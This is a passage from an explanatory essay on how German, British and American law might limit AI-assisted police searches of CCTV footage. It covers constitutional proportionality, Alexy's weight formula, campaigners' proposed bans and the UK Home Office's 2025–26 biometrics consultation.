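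The judges accepted that automation can also make an intrusion milder, because software checks most records within seconds and nothing further happens to people it does not match. This resembles the argument that an AI search exposes fewer strangers to human eyes. In Germany, however, automation only reduces the intrusion. *Stellungnahme Sicherheitspaket* (2026), by GFF, the civil-liberties group that organised the Hesse and Hamburg complaints, cites a 2018 decision in which the court held that a comparison intrudes even on people who do not match. That decision was about number-plate checks, which most American judges have not regarded as searches.

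All these criteria apply to what a law permits. Hesse and Hamburg argued that police did not do everything the laws allowed and that current software could not do it all. The judges replied that severity depends on which intrusions are legally possible. In the Norfolk case, by contrast, Judge Davis considered only the features the city had. The difference is large when officers can type any search into a text box, because a German law that allowed them to search video without further limits would have to meet the requirements for the most intrusive query anyone could type.

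On this approach both laws failed. They put almost no limits on data or methods, so police could compile comprehensive profiles "with a single click", yet they required only a justified "individual case". The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the Hamburg provision but let Hesse's continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on conditions summarised in its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Officers had to have specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state, and confirm this in writing each time.

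### Three levels of justification

The court tied the severity of an analysis to the reasons police must have for it, which gives three levels.

The strict level applies to serious intrusions, for example when software can produce a precise record of somebody's movements. Police then need the same grounds as for other intrusive secret surveillance. There must be an identifiable danger, meaning specific facts that point to a foreseeable kind of incident and to particular people. The danger must also threaten something as important as life, bodily safety, liberty or the existence of the state.

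At the middle level, police may act on an identifiable danger to something less vital, such as the danger of a crime of considerable but not extreme gravity. They may also act on vaguer signs if life or something comparable is at stake.

At the lightest level, purpose limitation can be enough, provided the law restricts the data and methods so tightly that the analysis gives police no deeper insight into people's lives than they could realistically have gained without it, "albeit more slowly and laboriously". It can also be enough for analysis that only identifies dangerous places. Even in these cases, police may not run people's data through the software without grounds. At every level, the court requires transparency, legal remedies and oversight, with written reasons in each case that a data protection officer can check.

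These levels are for prevention, where the test in German law is danger. Detectives investigating a past crime have to show suspicion instead, and the court did not set out an equivalent scale for them. These levels therefore apply only by analogy to the many footage searches that would take place in such investigations.

### The five queries on the court's scale

No German court has ruled on queries like the five examples, but the criteria sort them fairly well. In the table, each search covers the whole archive, which holds 30 days of footage from 500 cameras.

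| Query | Starting point | What the results reveal | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van with a ladder | Usually a witness's description | Where vehicles of one kind were | Middle |
| Red jacket and rucksack | Usually a witness's description | Many strangers in similar clothes | Middle |
| Man with a limp | Usually a witness's description | A bodily condition | Strict |
| People with protest placards | No suspect | Political opinions | Strict |
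| "Find this person again" | One particular person | A month of someone's movements | Strict |

The van search covers far more than officers could watch, which rules out the lightest level, but it reveals little about anyone's life. The search for the red jacket is harder to place because officers may stop and question the people it finds. If police followed up every result, the risk to uninvolved people could place it at the strict level. The searches for the limp and the placards involve characteristics listed in Article 3(3), and the placard search also does not start from a suspect.

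The last query shows that the criteria can conflict. The court considers a search for a specific person less serious than an open one, and a photograph is about as specific as a search can get. But the search produces a record of where that person went, and the court named movement profiles as an example of a serious intrusion. The result probably matters more than the specificity, because otherwise police could track anyone for a month on weak grounds as long as they had a picture.

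### Testing the lightest level on 360,000 hours

Applying the lightest level requires estimating what police could realistically have found without the software. This is easy for a search of the whole archive. No force would spend 26 officer-years looking for a van, so such a search always gives police more than they could have found otherwise.

Smaller searches are less clear-cut. An officer who spends an eight-hour day looking for the van, playing footage at eight times normal speed, can get through 64 hours of it, for instance four hours from each of 16 cameras. A murder squad might assign ten officers for four 40-hour weeks. They would cover 12,800 hours, which is an enormous effort but still less than 4 per cent of the archive. That is about 18 cameras for the whole month, or all 500 cameras for a little over a day.

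A lot therefore depends on the word "realistically". If it means the most that police could ever manage, the van search could cover 12,800 hours too. If it means what they would have done in the case at hand, the van search could cover 64 hours and the murder search 12,800. The second meaning makes more sense, because it links the amount of footage to the gravity of the crime. But the court did not say which it meant, and officers can hardly estimate before each query what they would have done without it. A law would have to turn the standard into a maximum number of cameras and hours.

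Even then the test would have a gap for small batches of footage. Three cameras might record an entire two-hour demonstration, and one officer could watch the six hours of footage in a day and note everyone with a placard. The software finds nothing that she could not have found, so on the court's wording the query may qualify for the lightest level, although it produces a collection of people sorted by political opinion. The same applies to a search for a man with a limp on a handful of cameras. The test measures what automation adds, which for a small batch is mainly speed. Any protection for the marchers then has to come from limits on recording the march and on the purposes for which police may use the recording.

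Officers could also split a large search into small ones. Fifty searches of 64 hours each would cover 3,200 hours, and none would exceed a day's viewing.

### From linked databases to footage

The judgment did not concern video. Hesse's platform joined different kinds of records from separate sources, and the judges worried about what the links between them would reveal. A city's cameras produce one kind of record, and searching the footage for a white van does not link records, so the judgment fits simple searches only loosely. It fits person re-identification much better, because the software connects separate sightings into a profile that did not exist before.

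The point about human labour applies to video search with little change, as does the principle that a law is judged by what it allows. The criteria are also general enough to cover video, which the court itself mentioned as a format that lawmakers can restrict. *Artificial intelligence in court*, a blog post from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digitalisation, argues that the reasoning extends to other uses of such technology by the state and sums up the court's position on AI as "yes, but". Fundamental rights mainly bind public authorities, however, so a shopping centre that searches its own recordings is subject mainly to data protection law.

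The index may need its own justification, separate from those for the recording and the search, because it exists before any officer types a query. The legal scholar Jonas Botta (2026) argues this for police databases in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*. In his view, merging them into a permanent pool is a serious intrusion in itself, because it brings in victims, witnesses and bystanders before anyone has run an analysis. He considers the existing and planned laws unconstitutional on this ground alone, since they set neither conditions nor time limits for keeping data in the pool.

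The argument is, if anything, stronger for video, where the software computes an embedding for every passer-by it detects. The credit that the court gave for speed also carries less weight here, because a plate check that finds nothing can be over in seconds, whereas an index keeps the non-matches for the next query. The opposing argument is that nobody learns anything about a passer-by from a stored list of numbers until an officer searches it. Judge Davis reasoned in much this way about photographs that nobody had consulted. German courts are unlikely to accept that as a complete answer, because they already treat a comparison without a match as an intrusion.

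### Similar arguments in Britain and the United States

The idea that each step needs its own justification is found outside Germany too. The European Court of Human Rights looks separately at how a state collects, stores and uses personal data.

Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer at Queen Mary University of London, made a related argument in the Modern Law Review in 2024 about British police use of retrospective facial recognition, which compares a face in an existing image or recording with a database of known faces. He argues that it is a step change in what police surveillance can do and that human rights law has to develop to deal with it. Face matching differs from search by description because it aims to identify a person from the start, but it too changes what police can learn from images they already have. An assessment that covered only the recording would miss that change.

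In the United States, Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has long argued that the justification for a search should be roughly proportionate to its intrusiveness. He applied this principle to digital policing in his 2022 book Virtual Searches. American courts mostly either require a warrant or require nothing. Under Slobogin's principle, a judge could ask for a little justification for the van, more for the red jacket and a great deal for a month of somebody's movements. His test is narrower than the European one, which asks four questions, because it mainly compares the intrusion with the strength of the police's reasons. It is quite close to the German court's three levels.

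The proposal has some support in existing law. Since Terry v. Ohio in 1968, officers have been able to stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion, which is less than the probable cause they need for an arrest. Slobogin has also used surveys in which people rate how intrusive various police methods are, which gives courts more than their own intuition to rely on. But the Supreme Court has not adopted a sliding scale for digital records. In Chatrie it treated even a short look at location data as a search, which usually requires a warrant. A judge who thinks police shouldn't need a warrant to look for a white van in footage may then prefer to find that there was no search.

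### After the judgment

The Federal Constitutional Court returned to police databases in *Federal Criminal Police Office Act II* (1 October 2024). It held that police must in principle delete data once they have closed the case for which they collected it, unless the data has meanwhile given them a specific lead. The law may let the Federal Criminal Police Office keep data on people charged with crimes as a precaution only if it sets a time limit and requires factual signs that the person is likely to be connected to future offences. The decision was not about cameras, but if the court applied the same reasoning to a video index, police would struggle to keep embeddings of passers-by for long, because they have no such signs about any of them.

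Legislators responded to the 2023 judgment by creating more powers. Michael Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state legislation. He notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on security authorities' information powers, the court had also asked for improvements without rejecting the instrument altogether. One federal proposal, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would allow automated analysis across separate criminal proceedings.

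Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers make so little use of the means the court gave them, especially the choice of which data to include. Lena Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that analysis needs legal limits because human limits are becoming obsolete. She turns the court's point about labour into a demand on parliaments.

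GFF has challenged two of the new laws before the court, and it had already challenged an older one in North Rhine-Westphalia. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* describes how the three complaints stand:

- North Rhine-Westphalia: GFF complained in October 2022, four months before the judgment, and the state amended its law extensively in late 2025. In February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint, and the state's police may still use Gotham.
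- Hesse: GFF challenged the replacement law in June 2024. The case is pending.
- Bavaria: GFF complained in July 2025 about the state's version of the software, VeRA, which it says police had used for at least a year without a legal basis. This case is also pending.

The law professor Tobias Singelnstein (2024) set out the new Hesse complaint in *Verfassungsbeschwerde*. The case could settle some of what the 2023 judgment left open about AI. Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026), writing for an association of hackers that has long opposed automated data analysis software, told the court in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* that Hesse removed restrictions on AI from its law in December 2024. According to them, the categories of data in the new law are wide enough to include video, and the software could technically sort people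 by outward features such as hair, visible tattoos or scars. That would bring the platform close to search by description. They do not show that Hesse's police search video this way.

They also cite reporting that police use hessenDATA about 15,000 times a year, roughly 60 times per working day. Before the judgment the figure was about 14,000 cases. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, but they don't suggest that police rarely used the software after the judgment. According to the same reporting, Hesse did not reduce the amount of data the system processes and only hid some results from the roughly 2,000 officers with access. Hesse's licence for the Palantir software is due to run out in 2027, according to n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026).

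In its *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), GFF challenges biometric video surveillance in Frankfurt before a lower court. It argues that the law lets police search for people when the danger is too slight. One of its objections is that the text of the law sets no danger threshold at all for missing persons. The case concerns thresholds for software that looks for particular people in camera images, which is much closer to video search than a platform of linked files is.

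## The view that balancing is too weak and some searches should be banned

Hesse lost its case in 2023, wrote a new law and kept its software. People who want some searches banned outright expect that balancing will usually end this way, with a court weighing privacy against safety and asking for better conditions while police keep the tool. Some of the arguments for bans come from philosophers of law who doubt that anyone can weigh a right against a public benefit, and the rest come from campaigners, who care more about the results of balancing.

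### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, made the best-known attempt to show that balancing is more than a judge's gut feeling. In the version that Alexy (2003) set out in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, a judge grades the intrusion as light, moderate or serious. She then grades, on the same scale, how badly the public aim would suffer if the state held back. The worse the intrusion, the more the aim has to matter. Alexy turns the comparison into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

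W = (I × Rᵢ) / (J × Rⱼ)

I is the grade of the intrusion and J is the grade of the damage to the aim. Each scores 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. The two Rs express how sure the court is of the facts on each side, scoring 1 if the facts are reliable, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are not evidently false. The full formula also has a factor for the general importance of each principle, which cancels out when the two are equal. The right outweighs the aim if W is above 1, and the aim outweighs the right if W is below 1. At exactly 1, balancing gives no answer.

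Suppose police want to search the whole 30-day archive for a robber whom the victim remembers only by his red jacket and rucksack. A judge might consider the intrusion moderate (2) and certain to happen (1). She might think it serious to leave a violent robber at large (4), but only plausible that the search will find him (½). Then W = (2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1, a tie. A judge who thought the intrusion light would get ½ and allow the search, and one who thought it serious would get 2 and forbid it.

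Alexy also uses the formula to work backwards from a ruling. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis in 1994, it accepted that parliament's evidence for the ban was uncertain but "maintainable", which scores ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the denominator is 4 × ½ = 2. The ban could survive only if W was no higher than 1, so the court must have regarded the intrusion on liberty as moderate at most, although it never said so.

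### Whether privacy and safety share a scale

Many critics reply that a right and the interest weighed against it have no common unit. Francisco Urbina, a legal philosopher, argued this in a 2017 book. Stacey's *The Rule of Law Sold Short* summarises him as saying that comparing the two makes no more sense than ranking happiness against blue paint. Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, thought that without rational standards judges weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively".

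Alexy answers that judges compare how much each interest matters under the constitution, not the interests themselves, and that lawyers can argue about this with reasons. His example is a case against the satirical magazine Titanic, which had called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court had awarded the officer 12,000 marks, which the Federal Constitutional Court regarded as a serious intrusion on free speech. It found that the first phrase, one of a series of silly captions, did him moderate harm at most, but that the second humiliated him badly, so it allowed damages only for the second. Few people would find that ranking arbitrary, even though free speech and personal dignity have no common unit either.

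The example works because one insult is much more serious than the other. Judges don't need a formula to allow the search for the van after a murder, or to forbid tracking someone for a month because they dropped litter. Most of the disputed video searches fall between these extremes, and Alexy admits that in some cases judges can barely tell a light interference from a serious one.

The choice of numbers in Alexy's formula can also decide a case. Any rising set of scores gives the same winner when a judge only compares two grades, but not always once she multiplies by reliability. If the three grades score 1, 3 and 9, the robbery tie becomes 0.67 and police may search. If they score 1, 3 and 4, it becomes 1.5 and police may not. Alexy doubles the score at each grade because he thinks a right should resist more strongly the deeper the state cuts into it. This explains why the steps should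 widen, but not why each should be exactly twice the last. He says the numbers only illustrate judgements that lawyers have to defend in words. That concession answers most of the objection, but it also greatly weakens the formula's claim to settle close cases.

Ríos Carrillo takes a middle position in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*. He accepts that some conflicts between constitutional principles can't be settled by ordinary comparison, but thinks proportionality can still apply if it isn't treated as trading an amount of one principle for an amount of another.

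### Whether rights should be on the scales at all

Some critics would object to balancing even if it could be done perfectly. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, complained in *Total Freedom* that balancing treats human rights as one kind of interest among others. If a right is only a heavy interest, enough small benefits can outweigh it. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* he called the method a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity". The legal scholar Grégoire Webber (2010) similarly argued in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship* that talk of cost and weight conceals more than it reveals about why people have rights.

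This is a practical worry for video search. A city could probably show that a month's record of everybody's movements would solve thousands of thefts. If solving each theft counts for a little, solving enough of them outweighs the privacy of everyone in the city.

Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, thinks this misdescribes what judges have to do. He uses a standard puzzle in which doctors could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five others. Lives share a unit, and five are more than one, but any court would find the killing disproportionate, because nobody can demand that sacrifice of him. For Möller, balancing means working out by moral argument what the state may ask of one person for the sake of others, and counting is only one way to do that. He also replies to Tsakyrakis's example, in which the European Court of Human Rights weighed a film-maker's free speech against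 the feelings of Austrian Catholics who did not have to watch the film. If protecting those feelings was a bad reason, Möller argues, the mistake was the court's and not the test's, because the judges should have rejected that reason at the first of the four questions, before any weighing.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, uses the final question in a similar way. Stacey recounts Barak's example of an apple thief whom the owner can stop only by shooting him. Shooting passes the necessity question because nothing milder would work, and it fails only on the final question, whether the apples are worth a man's life.

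Urbina (2014), in *Is it Really That Easy?*, replied that Möller had defended the test by removing its content. If balancing just means reasoning well about everything relevant, it doesn't guide judges, and nobody can predict what they will decide. Urbina would have courts define rights narrowly and then allow no exceptions. *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* proposes something similar, with fixed rules on which principle takes priority.

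Stacey's review replies that somebody has to decide where a narrow right ends, and will do so by weighing the same considerations. *On Apples and Oranges*, an answer to another critic, calls some of the proposed alternatives "disguised and conceptually retooled forms of proportionality analysis". That seems right, but a parliament can still weigh a type of search once, carefully, and write the result down as a flat rule, so that no officer or judge has to weigh it again. European human rights law already contains such a rule in its ban on torture, which has no exceptions, even for a prisoner who knows where a bomb is. The case for bans therefore depends on evidence that weighing case by case goes wrong in a predictable direction, whichever side is right in the philosophical dispute.

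### Small losses spread over everyone

Campaigners argue that balancing is too weak because it weighs each search separately. A robbery has a victim whom an officer can name, while the innocent people in the archive each lose very little, and almost none of them will ever find out. In a single search, the need to solve the robbery outweighs the intrusion, as it should. The same reasoning justifies another search the next day, and after some thousands of searches police have examined everyone in the city many times without anyone having weighed the total intrusion.

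Live facial recognition in London gives some idea of how this works in practice. The technology compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, reported in *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026) that every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. The lists would surely have differed more if officers had asked each time who was likely to walk past that camera. According to the police file, each deployment has its own justification, but the similar list sizes suggest that police used the same one repeatedly.

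Thresholds can also become too low. In its *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*, Big Brother Watch complains that the Metropolitan Police define a serious crime as one for which an adult could go to prison for a year or more. The campaign group also describes a 62-year-old woman who was added to a shop chain's facial recognition list after staff wrongly accused her of stealing paracetamol worth 39 pence.

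These are arguments against weighing each use in isolation, and there is a remedy short of a ban. A court can judge the whole programme, as the German judges did when they asked what the Hesse law permitted in total. Liberty itself asks for attention to the cumulative effect of facial recognition on one area. But a court can only do this once someone brings a case, and by then the cameras and the index are usually in place. Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, goes further in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. It argues that the cumulative effect amounts to mass surveillance and that no legal framework can contain it.

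### What campaigners want to ban

The three groups wrote their submissions for the Home Office, and they differ more than their shared alarm suggests:

| | Live facial recognition | Facial recognition on stored images | Software that infers emotions or behaviour | Search by clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother Watch | Ban | Only for suspects in listed sexual, violent, terrorist and burglary offences | Broadly ban | Not discussed |
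| Liberty | Ban by default, with exceptions for serious need | Same list of offences | Ban emotion recognition in principle | Regulate |
| Statewatch | Ban | Stop now | Ban | Not discussed |

Of the three groups, only Liberty discusses search by clothing, which the Home Office calls object recognition. Liberty points out that such software, like a number plate, can be used to track a person without biometric data. It wants the law to cover this software but does not ask for a ban. Big Brother Watch would ban all use of facial recognition by private companies and councils, whereas Liberty would leave shops to a separate law unless they deal with the police. Both regard the EU's AI Act, which already bans some uses of biometrics, as a model or a minimum. Statewatch thinks the Act's safeguards are vague and easy to get round.

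Two further organisations have campaigned mostly against biometric surveillance. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, ran a petition called Reclaim Your Face from 2021 to ask the European Commission to ban indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to mass surveillance. Privacy International, a London charity, wrote to Parliament with Liberty and other groups in 2021 to ask for a ban on live facial recognition in public places. It has also warned that software can recognise people by their walk when their faces are covered. Both organisations' concerns extend beyond the face, but neither the petition nor the letter was meant to address searches by typed description, such as a search for someone in a particular coat.

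These demands would therefore still allow most of the five example queries, including the searches for the white van and the red jacket. The man with a limp is a borderline case, because Statewatch's proposed ban on inferring things about people might cover a search that picks them out by how they move. "Find this person again" would be banned if the software matches faces, but not if it matches clothes and build.

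Liberty's red line concerns facial recognition at protests, but the United Nations police guidance it relies on is broader. The guidance opposes using digital technologies to "categorize, profile or remotely identify" people before, during or after protests. A search for everyone carrying a placard sorts marchers by their cause, so the guidance covers it even if the search doesn't use facial recognition.

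Campaigners started with faces because, Big Brother Watch argues, a face is hard to hide and almost impossible to change. A search for a jacket loses its target when the wearer changes clothes. This makes it much less effective than a face search for following someone over a month, but hardly less effective over a single afternoon, which is how long most marches last.

### Whether surveillance keeps people away

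Campaigners also claim that people who expect to be watched will stay at home or keep quiet, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This is the hardest harm to weigh because it consists of things that did not happen, and people cite it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Liberty quotes a 2019 figure from the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor. In a survey, 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew police would use live facial recognition. That share is large, but people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Most respondents of all ages accepted police use of the technology, and even more accepted it for pursuing serious offenders.

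Studies of actual behaviour mostly concern the internet. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much online traffic the agency collected. Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, published a study in 2016 of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the revelations, fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and had not fully recovered more than a year later. Some of the drop may reflect changes in the news, but its timing suggests that the revelations contributed. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar though smaller effect in Google data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners, where people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the American government.

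Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communications researcher, ran an experiment with 255 participants, also published in 2016. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, showed them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, and asked whether they would comment on it. The reminder made people who thought they held a minority view less willing to speak, particularly those who considered the monitoring justified. This fits the campaigners' claim fairly well, because the reminder discouraged people who saw themselves as dissenting.

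The most direct evidence on cameras and street protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) used records of nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, and found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used the fact that more people protest on fine days. Fine weather increased protest less in places that had bought more of the technology. But Chinese protesters risk prison, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to the effect in Croydon.

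However, the threat of being identified does not always deter protesters. Hungary passed a law in 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. That June, the Budapest march drew the largest crowd in its history, well over 100,000 by the organisers' estimate. One event proves little, and the ban had itself become something to protest against. A smaller, less famous march might have fared worse.

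None of these studies tested search by description, which would be difficult to test. A chilling effect depends on what people believe about surveillance, so police would deter nobody by searching protest footage in secret but might deter many people by falsely claiming to search it. Deterrence is therefore an unreliable measure of the harm, since a person whom officers have secretly listed as a protester has lost something even if she goes on marching.

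Under Alexy's formula, uncertainty about the harm weakens the campaigners' case. If a judge grades the damage to free assembly as serious but thinks the evidence only plausible, the damage counts for 4 × ½ = 2, the same as a moderate harm that is certain. This reduction does not apply if the case against searching protest footage rests on the intrusion on the marchers' privacy, which is certain.

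### What a ban would also stop

Big Brother Watch would allow facial recognition on stored images only when police suspect the person pictured of a listed offence, and says officers should not search for victims or witnesses. Taken literally, this rule would stop police from using a missing child's photograph to search footage from a railway station. Few members of the public would accept that. Liberty doesn't accept it either, and the exceptions it borrows from the AI Act include searches for missing people and for victims of abduction and trafficking.

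Searching by description is, if anything, better suited to such cases. When a seven-year-old disappears, her parents can say that she had a green coat and yellow wellingtons, and an officer can type that in and search 500 cameras while colleagues search the park. A flat ban on the software would delay that search by hours. It would also stop police from using the software to look for a man who had just stabbed someone and whom witnesses could describe but not name. Statewatch accepts such losses when it calls for an immediate stop to biometric policing. Its submission then lists safeguards in case ministers refuse, including an independent body that could reject any request. Proposing a fallback is sensible politics, but it is in some tension with the claim that no safeguards can ever be enough.

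A ban on a named technology also becomes outdated as technology changes. Campaigners fought facial recognition around 2020, but by 2024 Verkada's customers could search footage by typing a description of somebody's clothes. A law that banned matching faces would still allow that search, and might push police towards it. Liberty recognises the problem and suggests a "technology-blind" alternative, in which a new oversight body would test any biometric, inferential or object recognition tool for scientific validity, discrimination and effects on rights, and would block any that failed. This would stay relevant longer than a list of banned technologies, but it would leave the balancing to officials, which supporters of bans wanted to avoid.

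Parliament could instead ban searches by purpose. A rule that police may not search footage for people on the basis of their political opinions or religion would cover searches for people carrying placards, even if the software changed. It would still allow the search for the girl in the green coat. Officers investigating an assault at a march could also look for the attacker by his clothes, but it would be hard to draft rules for the bystanders who appeared in the results with their placards. Police would also argue that the best way to find a man who attacked someone with a placard is to search for the placard. Parliament could allow that search for one described person and forbid a search for everyone who carried a placard, although the two queries might be nearly the same.

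## The view that legislators should set thresholds for each kind of search in advance

A ban on searching footage for people's political views would settle only one kind of query. For the others, Parliament could specify in advance which offences justify each kind of search, who must approve it and what safeguards apply. Courts could still apply the proportionality test to any individual search, but legislators would already have worked out most of the answer for officers.

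British law already sets thresholds in advance for some other police powers. How long police may keep and search a person's DNA depends partly on whether they arrested that person for a "qualifying offence", which includes sexual, violent, terrorist and burglary offences. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it a crime for an agency to intercept phone calls without lawful authority.

The case for extending this to video rests largely on the campaigners' complaint that nobody weighs the searches together when officers judge each one alone. Legislators can consider all the searches of one kind together, hear objections, and raise the threshold if police search more often than expected. The volume of searches is another reason to set thresholds in advance. Police in England and Wales already run more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on one national database, too many to argue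 each one from first principles.

This view assumes that legislators can identify the kinds of search before an officer runs one. That assumption is fairly safe for phone taps, but much less so for AI video search, where officers can type queries in their own words.

### The Home Office's three classes

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, ran a consultation on such a law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It mainly concerned facial recognition, for which police rely on common law powers and a patchwork of statutes and guidance in which the Court of Appeal found gaps in the 2020 Bridges case. The department said that a resident of Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies to understand why police may scan faces on her high street. *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), from the office of Jonathan Hall,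 the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, accepted that the present framework gives neither police nor public enough confidence.

In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the department also asked which other technologies the law should cover, and sorted them into three classes:

- Biometric technologies match fingerprints, DNA or faces. Voices and ways of walking may follow.
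- Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to work out what someone is feeling or doing. One example is software that alerts police when somebody repeatedly paces a known suicide hotspot.
- Object recognition matches things such as hats, bags and vehicles.

To illustrate the third class, the department described police searching hundreds of hours of high street CCTV for a particular colour and style of jacket, to trace the route of a man wanted for a violent offence. This closely resembles the search for the red jacket. Question 3 asked whether the law should apply to technology that can identify clothing, belongings or vehicles. The department's officials were leaning towards including it, and the reason given in the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) is that legislation should keep up with new technology.

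The consultation then listed nine factors for judging how far a use intrudes on privacy. Several apply easily to footage: whether police act openly or secretly, whether the place is public or private, whether the person is the intended subject of an investigation, who sees the results, how many people the search affects, and whether the data was first collected for another purpose. Two others are whether people gave their data voluntarily and whether the software locates people, identifies them or draws inferences about them.

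The ninth, which the department put first, is the seriousness of the harm that police want to prevent or detect. Using this to measure intrusion looks like a mistake, because the people in the footage lose as much privacy when police are looking for a murderer as when they are looking for a bicycle thief. A murder does give police a better reason to search, but a law that treated a search as less intrusive because the offence was grave, and then weighed the gravity of the offence against that reduced intrusion, would count it twice.

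There is a bigger gap for video search. Six of the nine factors refer to biometric data or processing, and the department states its rule that use must always be demonstrably necessary and proportionate only for biometric and inferential technology. The law might therefore cover object recognition without applying this central rule to it. The factors also don't mention how long a trail the search produces, or whether the results reveal someone's health, religion or politics.

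The department suggested different levels of approval for different searches. Trained staff could make some on their own authority, a senior officer would have to sign off others, and an independent body might decide on the most intrusive. Police guidance already has a version of this for live facial recognition, under which a superintendent authorises each deployment in writing, or an inspector if it is urgent.

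Offence thresholds proved harder to set. The department surveyed 3,920 adults about when police could acceptably use facial recognition. For searches of recorded images, 91 per cent accepted it for murder, 83 per cent for burglary, theft and robbery, and 61 per cent for antisocial behaviour. Because a majority accepted the technology for each offence listed, the results offer no obvious place to draw a line. The survey didn't ask about searches by clothing. According to the options assessment, the government was not certain that the law should make seriousness a deciding factor. That uncertainty is odd, because an offence threshold is one of the main things a statute could add to the existing rules.

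### Scope by activity

Several replies objected to the three classes themselves. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform and human rights organisation, wants the law to be based on a tool's purpose and function, and to cover any tool that police use to identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer information about people. A search for red jackets classifies people and matches them to a description, so the law would cover it even if the software uses no biometric data.

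In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Marion Oswald, Carole McCartney and colleagues (2026), from a Northumbria University project on AI in criminal justice, argue that a closed list of technologies would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. They instead drafted a definition that covers any processing of biometric, physiological, behavioural or bodily information, as well as the automated analysis or tracking of images of a person's "possessions, clothes/footwear or distinguishing features". They include objects because an object is often a proxy for the person who carries it. The issue is already practical, and they cite a trial by Cumbria's police of BriefCam, a program that can filter recorded footage.

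William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, took much the same position in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026). He asked for a law that covers object tracking and prohibits any activity it does not list until Parliament has debated that activity. He and the Northumbria group both model their proposals on the Investigatory Powers Act, so an unauthorised search would be an offence and not merely a breach of guidance.

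Both would also sort activities into low, medium and high risk by how intrusive they are and the harm at stake. In Webster's version, a police force carrying out a low-risk activity would follow a code of practice and accept audits. For medium risk, it would also have to notify a regulator of the evidence that the technology works. High-risk activities would need the regulator's approval beforehand.

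These proposals fit video search much better than the Home Office's classes do, but they don't distinguish the search for a white van from the placard search, which is the hardest distinction to make. Webster writes that police should use intrusive technologies only for "very serious offences". If the van search counts as intrusive, police could not run it after an ordinary burglary, although an officer may watch the same footage by eye. If it doesn't count, the rules would need some way to treat the placard search differently, and the definitions cover both in the same words. JUSTICE adds a requirement of reasonable suspicion tied to the context in which police use a tool. That would stop the placard search in most cases, because carrying a placard is no ground for suspicion. It might also stop police searching for a woman in a green coat who saw a stabbing and left before they arrived,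 since nobody suspects her of anything.

Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act requires the intelligence agencies to have a warrant before they keep and examine bulk personal datasets, which mostly concern people of no interest to them. Oswald and colleagues think a collection of CCTV images kept for analysis almost certainly counts as such a dataset, and see no valid reason why police should not face the same rule. This would put a threshold on holding a searchable archive as well as on each query. It would also address, at least in Britain, the concern that an index intrudes on privacy before anyone searches it.

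### Who would write the details

Respondents also disagree about how much of this belongs in an Act of Parliament. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, recommends putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in primary legislation. Detailed rules would go in secondary instruments, which ministers can change more quickly. Webster agrees, and would leave lists of permitted technologies to codes that the regulator updates.

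The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, puts more weight on detail in the legislation itself. It asked for "a greater level of specificity" in the legislation about when police may use these tools, so that every regulator works from the same provisions, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*. The ICO also wants to keep data protection law central, according to its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026).

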